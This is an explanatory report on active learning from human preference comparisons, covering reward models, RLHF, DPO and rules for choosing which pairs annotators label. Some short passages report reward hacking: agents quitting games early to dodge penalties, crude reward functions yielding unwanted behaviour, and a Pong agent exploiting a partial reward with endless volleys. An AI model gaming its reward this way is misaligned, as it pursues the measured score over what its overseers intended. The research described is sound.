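# Active learning from human preference queries, and the assumption of fully interactive querying

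## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Active learning from human preference queries is a family of machine learning methods for finding out what people want. In each preference query, the learner shows a person two options, such as two ways for a car to cross a junction or two chatbot replies to the same message, and asks which is better. It chooses the queries whose answers should be most informative. The person who answers is called an annotator, and the answer is called a label. Labels cost money and require patience, so researchers in robotics and language model training have spent more than a decade trying to use fewer of them.

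These methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which a learner adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Its policy is the rule by which it acts. A language model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible response to a prompt. The reward is a number, and people usually supply it by writing a function that computes it from measurements. That works for a game with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two robot tasks where it doesn't, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough version of that function often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. This is called reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects examples,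 including agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

People could demonstrate the behaviour instead, but *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) points out that a robot arm with many joints is hard to steer well. People also often drive or reach for things differently from how they would like a machine to do it. And a learner that copies its teacher struggles to do better than the teacher.

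Scoring each behaviour from 1 to 10 avoids these problems, but the annotator has to keep the same scale in mind over hundreds of items. A comparison needs no such scale because the annotator judges two behaviours against each other, but it yields very little information. Bıyík, Talati and Sadigh (2021), who present *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning, say each pairwise answer gives at most one bit, so they consider it critical to choose well what people compare.

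In robotics and games, a query usually consists of two trajectories, which are records of what the agent saw and did over a period of time. Christiano and colleagues showed annotators pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and also let them answer that the clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. With language models, the annotator reads one prompt and two responses. Companies sometimes speed this up by asking for rankings. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine implies 36 pairwise comparisons, but much of the information in them overlaps. When the team shuffled these comparisons into the dataset as if they were separate, the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data.

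### From answers to a reward

To turn answers into numbers, the learner needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all the work in this area uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Suppose that each option has a reward r. The chance that a person prefers A to B is then the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two rewards are equal, the person picks each option with probability 0.50. If the rewards differ by 1, the person picks the better option with probability 0.73. A difference of 4 raises this to 0.98, so the person picks the worse option about once in 55 tries. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, and comparisons can never reveal the absolute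 level of a reward.

Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair had the same reward gap and people answered independently, that rate would imply a gap of roughly 1.6, with each annotator choosing the better response 84% of the time. The same rate could also arise if annotators had firm but different preferences, which a single reward function cannot represent. To allow for careless mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, even when the better option is obvious. This caps the probability of the expected answer at 95%.

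A reward model is a function, fitted to labels, that scores behaviours or responses. Fitting it means finding the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. The penalty for each label is −log P, where P is the probability the current model gave to the answer the person chose. This penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the preferred option 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point lower. The fitting procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty.

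In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum w · φ, where φ is a list of known features that the designer uses to describe each trajectory. Learning what the person wants then means learning the weights w. For example, a car's trajectories might be described by two features, progress along the road and closeness to other cars, to which a person gives weights of 1 and −2. If trajectory A has features (3, 1) and trajectory B has features (2, 1), their rewards are 1 and 0, so this person prefers A with probability 0.73.

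The learner needs only the difference between the two feature lists, ψ = φ(A) − φ(B), here (1, 0), because the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on w · ψ. Biyik and colleagues note that ψ captures everything a query can reveal. Whichever way the person answers, the learner can learn about the weight on progress from this pair, but nothing about the weight on closeness. If the person instead compares B with a trajectory C whose features are (4, 2), the difference is (2, 1), the rewards are equal, and the answer gives information about how the person trades one feature against the other. Most of the theory of choosing queries builds on the fact that the learner knows ψ before it asks and is trying to find out w.

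Known features are a strong assumption, because someone has to think of features like "closeness to other cars" in advance. Modern reward models are neural networks that learn their own features, but the linear model still partly applies. The usual reward model for text is a language model with one linear layer on top that outputs a single score. If we treat everything below that layer as fixed, the algebra is the same, except that φ is now a long vector encoding the prompt and response.

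### How language models learn from labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages, and InstructGPT is the standard example. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by some 40 contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked responses to prompts from a set of about 33,000, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the fine-tuned model on 31,000 further prompts without human labels, using the reward model to score its responses. Contractors preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

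By that last stage the reward model has taken the annotators' place, and any mistake it has learned becomes a target for the policy. Ouyang and colleagues found that such models predicted the choices of annotators in their training data 72% of the time, and those of other annotators 70% of the time. This is about as well as one annotator predicts another, and far from perfect. The policy therefore has to stay close to where it began. Formally, it maximises

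expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is its starting point, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the response probabilities have moved. The number β sets the price of moving. A policy that wanders off produces responses unlike any that people compared, and there the reward model is guessing.

In 2023 a group at Stanford found a way to drop the separate reward model. The method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it from the objective above. For any reward r, the best policy has a known form:

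π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y a response, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z(x) is hopeless in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards and gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The probability of each label then depends only on the policy and its starting point, and one can train the policy directly on the labels with the same −log P penalty that fits a reward model. The policy also serves as an implicit reward model, in which the reward of a response is β times the log of the factor by which training has changed the response's probability. With β at 0.1, an implicit reward gap of 1 means that training has multiplied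 the odds of the better response against the worse one by about 22,000. Over a few hundred words, a small shift in probability at each word is enough to produce this change.

DPO training gives the most weight to pairs that the current policy ranks incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. The weighted version matched or beat ordinary RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes DPO's appeal to its simpler implementation and more stable training.

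The two approaches are mostly alike for the purposes of this report, because both take a set of labelled pairs as input and neither specifies which pairs the set should contain.

### Passive and active learning

A passive learner uses comparisons that someone else assembled or that were drawn at random. An active learner selects, from the comparisons it could request, those whose answers should most reduce its epistemic uncertainty, the part of its uncertainty that more data would remove. Selecting better pairs does not remove the noise in people's answers.

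InstructGPT was passive in this sense, and so is the original form of DPO, which samples pairs of responses from the starting policy and has them labeled. A learner that collects new labels as its policy improves is still passive if it picks the pairs at random.

There are usually many pairs of responses to choose from. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) starts from the observation that a human label often costs much more than generating another response. Twenty responses to one prompt make 190 possible pairs. A thousand such prompts make 190,000, so a team that can afford 5,000 labels will leave more than 97% of the pairs unlabeled. The team has to choose which pairs to label, and it is an open question whether a formula chooses better than random selection.

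Choosing preference queries carefully is an older idea than chatbots. Research on preference elicitation, which studied how software can help a person make decisions, had already tried to limit the number of questions asked. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* makes the point that a good decision seldom needs full knowledge of someone's preferences, and that information can be ignored if the burden of obtaining it outweighs its benefit. Two groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had the agent choose which behaviour to show an expert next, and reached a competent policy on two small simulated problems with a couple of dozen rankings. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) generated new driving trajectories to use as queries,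 and in simulation their method found the right reward faster than non-active methods did. Christiano and colleagues brought preference queries to deep reinforcement learning the same year, with their own rough rule for selecting them. Most of the work on choosing queries for language models is recent. Han and colleagues list about half a dozen papers from 2024 and 2025 on choosing queries as labels come in.

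### The argument for choosing

The case for active querying, in robotics and in language models alike, rests on four premises:

1. Some comparisons tell the learner much more than others.
2. The learner can recognise them in advance.
3. It can ask them and have the answers in time.
4. The labels saved are worth more than the choosing costs.

If all four hold, active querying pays. They are separate claims, and a project can satisfy some of them and fail on the rest.

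A weak version of premise 1 follows from the linear model, since two trajectories with identical features have a ψ of zero and the learner can learn nothing from any answer about them. The stronger version, which includes the word "much", needs evidence. Premise 2 requires more, because the learner has to judge a question before it gets the answer, using the same partly trained reward model that it is trying to improve.

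In its strongest form, premise 3 assumes fully interactive querying, meaning that the learner chooses all its queries freely and receives each answer before choosing the next. Many published methods take this for granted. A team that already has a large set of comparisons and can pay for a few hundred more is in a mixed setting, where most of the data is fixed and the team can choose only the new queries.

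Premise 4 is the long-standing trade-off between effort and benefit in elicitation research. The proper baseline is random selection, which takes almost no effort to run and lets any number of annotators work at once.

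## What makes a comparison worth asking about

A person's answer can be hard to predict because the learner has too little information about what the person wants, or because the learner predicts that the person will find the two options about equally good. Only the first kind of uncertainty is epistemic. A selection rule is a formula that ranks possible queries by how useful their answers should be, and a good rule has to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty before the person answers.

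### Four reward models and two pairs

Suppose four reward models are equally plausible given the labels so far. On pair A, all four give a probability of 0.5 that the person prefers the first option. On pair B, two give 0.9 and two give 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5 on both pairs, so a learner that uses only the average can't tell the pairs apart.

Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each model by the probability it gave to the person's answer, then rescales the weights to sum to one. On pair A, every model gave the same probability, so the weights stay at 25% each. On pair B, if the person picks the first option, the weights of the two models that gave it a probability of 0.9 rise to 45% each, and the other two weights fall to 5% each.

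Entropy puts this in bits. For an answer with probability p it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.47 bits at p = 0.9 or 0.1. Four equally plausible models have an entropy of 2 bits. After the answer on pair B, the weights of 45, 45, 5 and 5% have an entropy of 1.47 bits, so the answer carried 0.53 bits about which model is right. The answer on pair A carried none.

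### Mutual information

The expected drop in entropy is the mutual information between the answer y and the reward parameters θ:

I = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)]

Computing it this way is slow. With 1,000 candidate pairs and two possible answers to each, the learner would have to update its beliefs 2,000 times to choose one question, and the entropy of a belief over many parameters is hard to calculate at all. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided both problems by turning the formula round:

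I = h(average of p) − average of h(p)

The averages are taken over the plausible reward models. The two versions are equal by Bayes' rule, and *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) gives the derivation line by line. Information gain is the expected logarithm of p(θ | y)/p(θ), and that ratio equals p(y | θ)/p(y), which involves only the probabilities of answers. Without any updating, the new formula gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 for pair B and 1 − 1 = 0 for pair A.

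The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is to the learner now. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the learner knew the true reward. A query scores well if the plausible models make confident predictions that contradict one another, which is why Houlsby and colleagues call the rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. They also explain that dropping the second term gives maximum entropy sampling, which works for measurements whose noise is the same everywhere. With yes-or-no answers, it can keep asking about cases near the boundary between yes and no, or where the answers are noisiest.

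The rule also works when the reward isn't a weighted sum of known features. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, applied it to a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar trajectories tend to have similar rewards. Their example is a robot playing a variant of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different amount. A weighted sum might need a feature for the distance to every target, whereas the Gaussian process needs only the speed and angle of the shot. For a Gaussian process, an approximate formula gives the mutual information from just the mean and variance of the reward gap.

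Mutual information identifies useful comparisons only as well as the set of models used to compute it allows. It also accounts for only the next question, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general.

### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues' driving study of 2017 used a different rule. Imagine the learner's belief as weight spread over all possible reward parameters w. Each answer multiplies the weight at every w by the probability that w gave to that answer. If the learner doesn't rescale afterwards, the total weight falls, and Sadigh and colleagues chose the query with the largest expected fall:

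E[1 − P(answer | query, w)]

The expectation is over both the plausible values of w and the answers the learner expects. The paper also proves a bound on the number of queries the method needs to converge.

For a choice between two options, the formula simplifies to 2p(1 − p), where p is the average prediction. It peaks at p = 0.5 regardless of what the individual models predict, so pairs A and B both get the top score. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed that even a query offering the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score. Either answer halves the weight of every model, so rescaling restores the original weights.

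Volume removal had nonetheless worked in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the many local optima in the search for the best query. The software usually settled on one of these, where the options at least differed. This is not a dependable safeguard. In their own experiments for *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) found that volume removal often got stuck.

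### Disagreement in an ensemble

A neural reward model has no convenient list of plausible alternatives, so researchers often train several copies from different starting points and treat them as one. This is an ensemble. The simplest rule asks about the pair on which the copies' predictions have the largest variance:

average of (p_k − p)²

where p_k is the prediction of copy k and p is the average. Christiano and colleagues' rough rule was of this kind. Pair A scores 0 and pair B scores 0.16. Identical options also score 0, because every Bradley-Terry model gives them a probability of exactly 0.5.

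Variance ignores where on the probability scale the disagreement lies. Let pair C have two predictions of 0.99 and two of 0.79, and pair D two of 0.6 and two of 0.4. The variance is 0.01 on both, but an answer about pair C is worth three times as much on average:

| Pair | Predictions of the four models | Volume removal | Variance | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
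| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.99, 0.99, 0.79, 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

In pair C, the person is 21 times as likely to pick the second option under two of the models as under the other two. In pair D, that ratio is at most 1.5 for either answer. For small disagreements, mutual information is roughly proportional to the variance divided by p(1 − p), so it measures disagreement relative to the noise in the answers. Volume removal ranks pair C last, below pair A, even though the learner can learn nothing from pair A.

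A more serious weakness is that copies trained on the same few labels can make the same mistake. Their variance is then zero on the comparisons that most need a label. Switching to mutual information doesn't help if it uses the same copies.

"Disagreement" also refers to another rule, which Bıyık and colleagues include in their APReL library. It selects two reward functions that are both plausible but differ strongly. A planner finds the best trajectory under each, and the person compares the two. The rule is meant to avoid the nearly identical options that volume removal tends to produce.

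### The information matrix

If the reward is a weighted sum w · φ, the learner can work out how much a comparison reveals about every weight at once. With ψ again the difference in features, the person picks the first option with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−w · ψ)). Write y = 1 if the person does pick it and y = 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the answer is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The logistic function has slope p(1 − p), so the derivative of this expression with respect to w is (y − p)ψ. Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p)ψψᵀ, where ψψᵀ is a square table containing the product of every two feature differences. This second derivative measures how sharply the probability of the observed answers falls as w moves away from its best value, and a sharp fall pins w down. It doesn't contain y, so for a given w the learner can calculate it before the person answers. Summing over all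 comparisons and reversing the sign gives the information matrix:

M = Σ p(1 − p) ψψᵀ

With enough answers, the inverse of M approximates the variances and covariances of the errors in the estimated weights.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the person is equally likely to pick either option. It falls to 0.20 for a reward gap of 1 and 0.018 for a gap of 4. For a given difference in features, a near-tie is the most informative comparison, because the learner could have predicted the answer to a lopsided one. But ψψᵀ grows with the square of the feature difference and is zero for identical options. The best comparison is therefore between two very different options that are about equally good, such as a fast drive that passes close to other cars and a slow one that keeps its distance.

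The learner often can't find a comparison with both a large feature difference and an uncertain answer. If two options differ in a single respect, their reward gap t is proportional to the feature difference, and the information is proportional to t²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person gives the expected answer. The information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the question is fairly easy and the person gives the expected answer 11 times out of 12. A gap of 0.5 yields less than a seventh as much information.

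Statisticians have several ways to summarise M as a single number. D-optimality maximises its determinant, which shrinks the volume of the region where the true weights probably lie. One more comparison multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) ψᵀM⁻¹ψ

Here ψᵀM⁻¹ψ is the variance of the predicted reward gap between the two options, so a learner following this rule queries pairs for which the gap is uncertain and the answer is hard to predict. When the belief about w is narrow and bell-shaped, half the logarithm of this factor approximates the mutual information, so the two rules rank queries in nearly the same way.

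The earlier driving example included a comparison about progress alone, with ψ = (1, 0), and a tie between progress and closeness, with ψ = (2, 1). If a learner can ask for 100 answers and uses 99 on the progress comparison and one on the tie, its standard error on the closeness weight is about 2.1, which is larger than the magnitude of the weight itself (−2). An even split reduces this error to 0.7 and raises the error on the progress weight only from 0.23 to 0.32. The even split is also D-optimal, and the determinant of its information matrix is 25 times that of the 99-to-1 split.

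G-optimality minimises the largest value of ψᵀM⁻¹ψ over all the comparisons the learner might have to predict. It guards against a single very bad prediction, whereas D-optimality can allow one if the overall volume is small. A classical theorem shows that in ordinary linear regression both criteria give the same allocation, if the learner can divide its effort freely and ask about everything it needs to predict. A third option is to maximise the smallest eigenvalue of M, which measures how much the learner knows about the weights in the direction where it knows least.

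All of these criteria evaluate p at one estimate of w, which comes from earlier answers and may be wrong. If the estimate implies a reward gap of 6, the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.0025, and the learner will almost never ask about that pair, even though an unexpected answer would be very informative. Mutual information averages over many plausible values of w, so this error affects it less early on. The matrix also takes the features as given, so it can't be used to detect a feature the designer left out.

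### Questions that people can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* describes a household robot that must learn how fast to reach for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally plausible. Using volume removal, the robot splits the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. People can't see the difference, so their answers are nearly random. Mutual information gives such a question a low score because it subtracts the expected noise in the answer, so it needs no extra term for how easy the question is.

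Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks, including driving, tossing an object into a basket and reaching with a robot arm. They drew 100 random reward functions and had the learner choose each query from 500,000 random queries. The learner found the right weights faster with mutual information than with volume removal on all four tasks. Mutual information also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random queries.

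The simulated users could then also answer "About Equal". In the model of this answer, a person who faces two equally good trajectories chooses it 46% of the time. Two identical trajectories are then no longer a perfect query for volume removal, because the person would often decline to choose between them. The extra answer reduced wrong answers under both volume removal and mutual information, but learning was still faster with mutual information.

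The user study had 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced them. After each question, they rated how easy it was to choose, from 1 to 7. They found the mutual information questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). They also reported being unable to tell the options apart more often with volume removal questions, a difference that was significant for driving and tossing but not for the Fetch robot. At the end, participants in the two simulations saw one trajectory optimised for each learned reward, and they preferred the one from mutual information (p < 0.05).

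This is good evidence that the flaw in volume removal affects real people. It is weaker evidence for mutual information in general, because no participant answered randomly chosen questions for comparison. The method also depends on its model of human choice. A question counts as easy if the model predicts a large reward gap, but a person might still struggle to compare two long or complicated trajectories that differ greatly in reward.

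The questions may not stay easy, either. As the plausible reward functions converge, they agree about most pairs that a person would find easy to compare, so the questions that are still informative are increasingly close calls. The simulations fit this pattern, since selecting queries by mutual information reduced wrong answers mainly in the early queries.

The study also proposes a rule for when to stop asking questions. The learner subtracts a penalty from each query's score, such as one for the time a person needs to answer it, and stops when even the best query has a negative score. In simulation, this rule came close to the best stopping point. The proof that the rule is optimal assumes that a question never becomes more valuable as answers come in, which isn't always true.

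Suppose a learner gives 95% probability to one reward function and spreads the other 5% evenly over 1,024 alternatives, and people answer without noise. No single comparison can be expected to yield more than 0.29 bits of information. If the effort of answering each one counts as a loss of 0.3 bits, a learner that looks only one question ahead stops at once. But a comparison that tests the favourite has a 1 in 20 chance of ruling it out. If suitable comparisons exist, ten more questions would then yield a full bit each. Asking the first question, and continuing only if the favourite is ruled out, has an expected net gain of about 0.34 bits.

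The same gap affected a second theorem in the study, which held that choosing one question at a time is nearly as good as planning the whole sequence. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of the work, drops this claim and acknowledges that mutual information has no such guarantee. Volume removal does have one, but it concerns weight before rescaling, and the paper notes that this guarantee has little bearing on how well the learner learns.

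### What the uncertainty should be about

The usual form of mutual information counts every bit of information about the reward parameters equally. But most users of a reward model want good behaviour from it, and many different parameters lead to the same behaviour. Houlsby and colleagues partly addressed this in 2011 with a version of their rule that counts information about parameters of interest but not about nuisance parameters. With a reward function, though, it is rarely obvious in advance which parameters are which.

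Lindner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that gathers food for a person in a small maze. The robot can take only four steps, and it doesn't know how much the person likes cherries, pears, apples or corn. Only two routes could be the best. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A learner that tries to reduce its uncertainty evenly would ask about all four foods.

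Their method, information-directed reward learning, has the learner sample several plausible reward functions and train a policy for each. It then finds the two policies π₁ and π₂ whose difference in expected total reward, G(π₁) − G(π₂), is most uncertain, and asks the question that is most informative about this difference:

maximise I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer)

If the belief about the reward is Gaussian, the learner chooses the two policies whose difference in value has the largest variance, then the query that is expected to leave that variance smallest. This is close to G-optimality, except that it considers only comparisons between policies that might be best.

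The largest gains came in two tasks where a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 queries, the policy learned with random queries fell short of the ideal by 11.8 points on one task and 15 on the other. Choosing queries for their mutual information with the whole reward did no better, with shortfalls of 13.3 and 17.2. Information-directed learning cut the shortfall to 2.4 and 2.2, without necessarily learning a more accurate reward overall. However, the simulated expert in these tasks gave each clip a numerical rating, which conveys much more information than a choice between two clips.

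The results with comparisons were more modest. The method beat the other methods in small grid mazes, but in the driving simulation its advantage over ordinary mutual information was small. Lindner and colleagues also tested a neural network version on eight standard simulated control tasks, with 1,400 comparisons per run. It learned faster on average, but results varied by task, and on a few, such as making a two-legged cheetah run, it did worse than random queries. They suspect that much of this variation came from which clips were available to ask about.

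Training the extra policies also takes time. The neural network version ran for about 80 hours on a single GPU, compared with 20 for the other methods. In the corridor tasks it took about 40 hours, compared with two or three. Training the candidate policies only once, at the start, reduced the time to between 10 and 20 hours but raised the shortfalls to 7.6 and 12, still lower than with random queries. The extra time is reasonable if labels are expensive and computing is cheap.

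The best policy is not the only possible target. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer supply a function f(w, w′) that measures how alike two reward functions are in the respects that matter. The learner then picks the query after which two reward functions drawn from its updated belief should be most alike on average. The score is

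Σ E[P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)]

with the sum running over the possible answers q. All the expectations use the learner's current belief, so it can compare queries without updating that belief for each one. Mutual information is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the updated probability of w.

Suppose that, of the four reward models, 1 and 2 lead to one best behaviour and 3 and 4 lead to another. Let f be 1 if two models lead to the same behaviour and 0 if they don't. Before any question, two models drawn at random agree half the time. Pair B separates models 1 and 2 from models 3 and 4, and its answer raises the chance of agreement to 0.82. On another pair, E, models 1 and 3 give 0.9 and models 2 and 4 give 0.1. Its answer also carries 0.53 bits, but the chance of agreement stays at 0.5. The two pairs have the same mutual information, although only pair B helps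 the learner decide what to do.

Ellis and colleagues tried several versions of f. One compares the answers that two reward functions predict, and another compares how they rank trajectories. They tested these versions on problems where the learner asks its questions in one setting and uses the reward in another. In one task, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the learned reward was meant for a different model of arm. In a language task, the learner asked for comparisons between comments from a Reddit forum for veterinary questions, then judged comments from a philosophy forum. Their rules beat mutual information in every setting, by up to 85% according to the paper.

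Those comparisons somewhat favour the new rules, because the designer gave them examples from the setting where the reward would be used, and mutual information had no way to use such examples. All the answers were also simulated, and in the language task "writing quality" meant a random weighting of features such as sentiment and readability. Matching f to the goal didn't always work best. In the language task, the version built to predict answers eventually overtook the ranking version on the measure the ranking version was built for. Ellis and colleagues suggest that choosing one question at a time may be the cause.

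A narrower target saves questions only if the designer has chosen the right one. Lindner and colleagues warn that their method may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises, since it is designed to find a good policy in one environment. If the maze changes so that the robot can reach the pear, it will have to ask more questions, because it has asked only about apples and corn.

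## Asking people about an agent's behaviour

The selection rules above rank a list of possible questions. An agent learning a task from scratch has to produce that list itself, because it can only ask about behaviour it can show, and an untrained agent mostly moves aimlessly. Christiano and colleagues built a loop in which people answer questions about what the agent does in practice, and their answers guide its further practice. Much of the later work on robots and games builds on their design.

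### The loop

Three processes run in parallel. In the first, the agent controls a simulated robot or plays an Atari game, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward predicted by the current reward model. In the second, the software pairs clips from the agent's trajectories and sends some of the pairs to annotators. In the third, it refits the reward model to the annotators' labels. No process waits for the others, so the agent keeps training while people answer, using a reward model that is slightly out of date.

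The software chooses its questions in the second process. The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the labels, so their predictions differ. The software draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and keeps the 10% on which the three predictions vary most. The agent learns from the average of the three networks' rewards.

The software asks most often at the start. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels concern clips from an untrained policy. The rate then falls, reaching half its initial level after 2 million time steps. If the early reward model is poor, the agent practises the wrong thing. But if the labels run out early, nobody judges the situations the agent reaches only once it is competent.

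Contractors did most of the labelling. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds per query. On eight robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels per task, or less than an hour of human time each, nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as effective as simulated ones to equally effective. On one task with a four-legged robot, human labels did better than simulated ones, apparently because people were instructed to prefer a robot standing upright.

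The seven Atari games took 5,500 labels each, or about five hours, and the results were more mixed. On Q*bert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human labels, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. Christiano and colleagues also suspected that their contractors' uneven pace hurt the results, because it concentrated the labels on whatever the agent was doing while people were working. Each result from human labels comes from a single run.

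The method also worked for behaviours that have no obvious reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 labels, which took under an hour to collect.

### Disagreement against random choice

To find out which parts of the loop mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time, using simulated annotators that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On some tasks, picking queries at random worked better than choosing them by disagreement. The team wrote that the ideal method would choose the queries expected to improve the agent most. The study made preference queries practical for deep reinforcement learning, but it is therefore weak evidence for premise 2, that the learner can recognise useful comparisons in advance.

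Another version, which collected all its labels at the beginning, failed more visibly. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward from early play, and the agent then optimised that part. Collecting labels on the agent's current behaviour (online data) guards against this, whether or not the learner chooses which pairs people compare.

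In the study, 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Even a selection rule that halved the number of labels would have saved only about $18 per run.

### Getting more from each label

The next large reduction in the number of questions came mostly from changes to other parts of the loop. In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), the agent first explores without asking any questions, and is rewarded for reaching states far from those it has already visited. The first questions then show people varied and fairly coherent behaviour instead of random twitching. The agent also keeps all its past experience, and the software recomputes the rewards in it whenever the reward model changes, so each new label improves how the agent uses all of that experience.

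On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward, using 1,400 labels from a simulated annotator. An updated version of the 2017 method fell short of its own counterpart trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. When the researchers acted as annotators, a one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50 labels. The backflip took 900 labels in 2017, which is a very large gap, though the comparison is not controlled.

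Lee and colleagues also compared choosing queries at random, by disagreement in the ensemble, and by entropy, which favours pairs whose predicted answer is close to 50-50. Disagreement and entropy both beat random choice on a four-legged walking robot, but neither did on two simpler robots.

The entropy rule's success is a little surprising, because the rule tends to pick close calls. It probably worked because the annotator in these experiments never made a mistake, so a 50-50 prediction almost always meant that the learner was missing information. The rule would waste more questions with real people, whose answers are noisy.

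*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that tests methods on simulated annotators with human failings. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, so it often errs when two clips are almost equally good. Others skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything good, call similar clips equal, or give more weight to the end of a clip. Wrong answers often led to poor performance, both for PEBBLE and for the updated 2017 method. Letting annotators skip pairs or declare ties did not, and it improved performance on the four-legged robot.

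The benchmark reproduced the earlier result on the four-legged robot. Choosing queries by disagreement or entropy beat choosing them at random, whereas spreading them as widely as possible over the agent's behaviour was no better than random and took longer to compute. With the annotator that could declare ties, the disagreement and entropy rules produced more ties than the other rules, but the agent still earned higher returns. This fits the information matrix, which also favours near-ties between very different options.

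### When the behaviour is already recorded

In some problems, acting is expensive or dangerous. A hospital can't give patients untested treatments just to give a learner something to ask about, but it may have thousands of records of past treatments. The learner can't collect new behaviour in this case, but it can still choose which records people compare, and all the labels come from those comparisons.

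Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, turned this into a method called OPRL. OPRL cuts the recorded trajectories into short segments and searches random pairs of segments for the pair whose label would be most informative. A person labels that pair, and OPRL refits the reward model and searches again. After the last label, it uses the reward model to assign a reward to every recorded step, then trains a policy by offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded data without the agent acting any further.

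The resulting policy can do things that appear nowhere in the recordings. In one dataset, a simulated ball moved between random points in an open space. One of the researchers compared segments and preferred those that went counter-clockwise, and the trained agent circled the space indefinitely, although no recorded segment contained a full circle. In another dataset, a cart with a pole attached moved at random, and the pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 steps out of 200. Training on preferences for balance raised the average to 111. The reward model scores each step separately, so the policy can combine good pieces of many mediocre trajectories.

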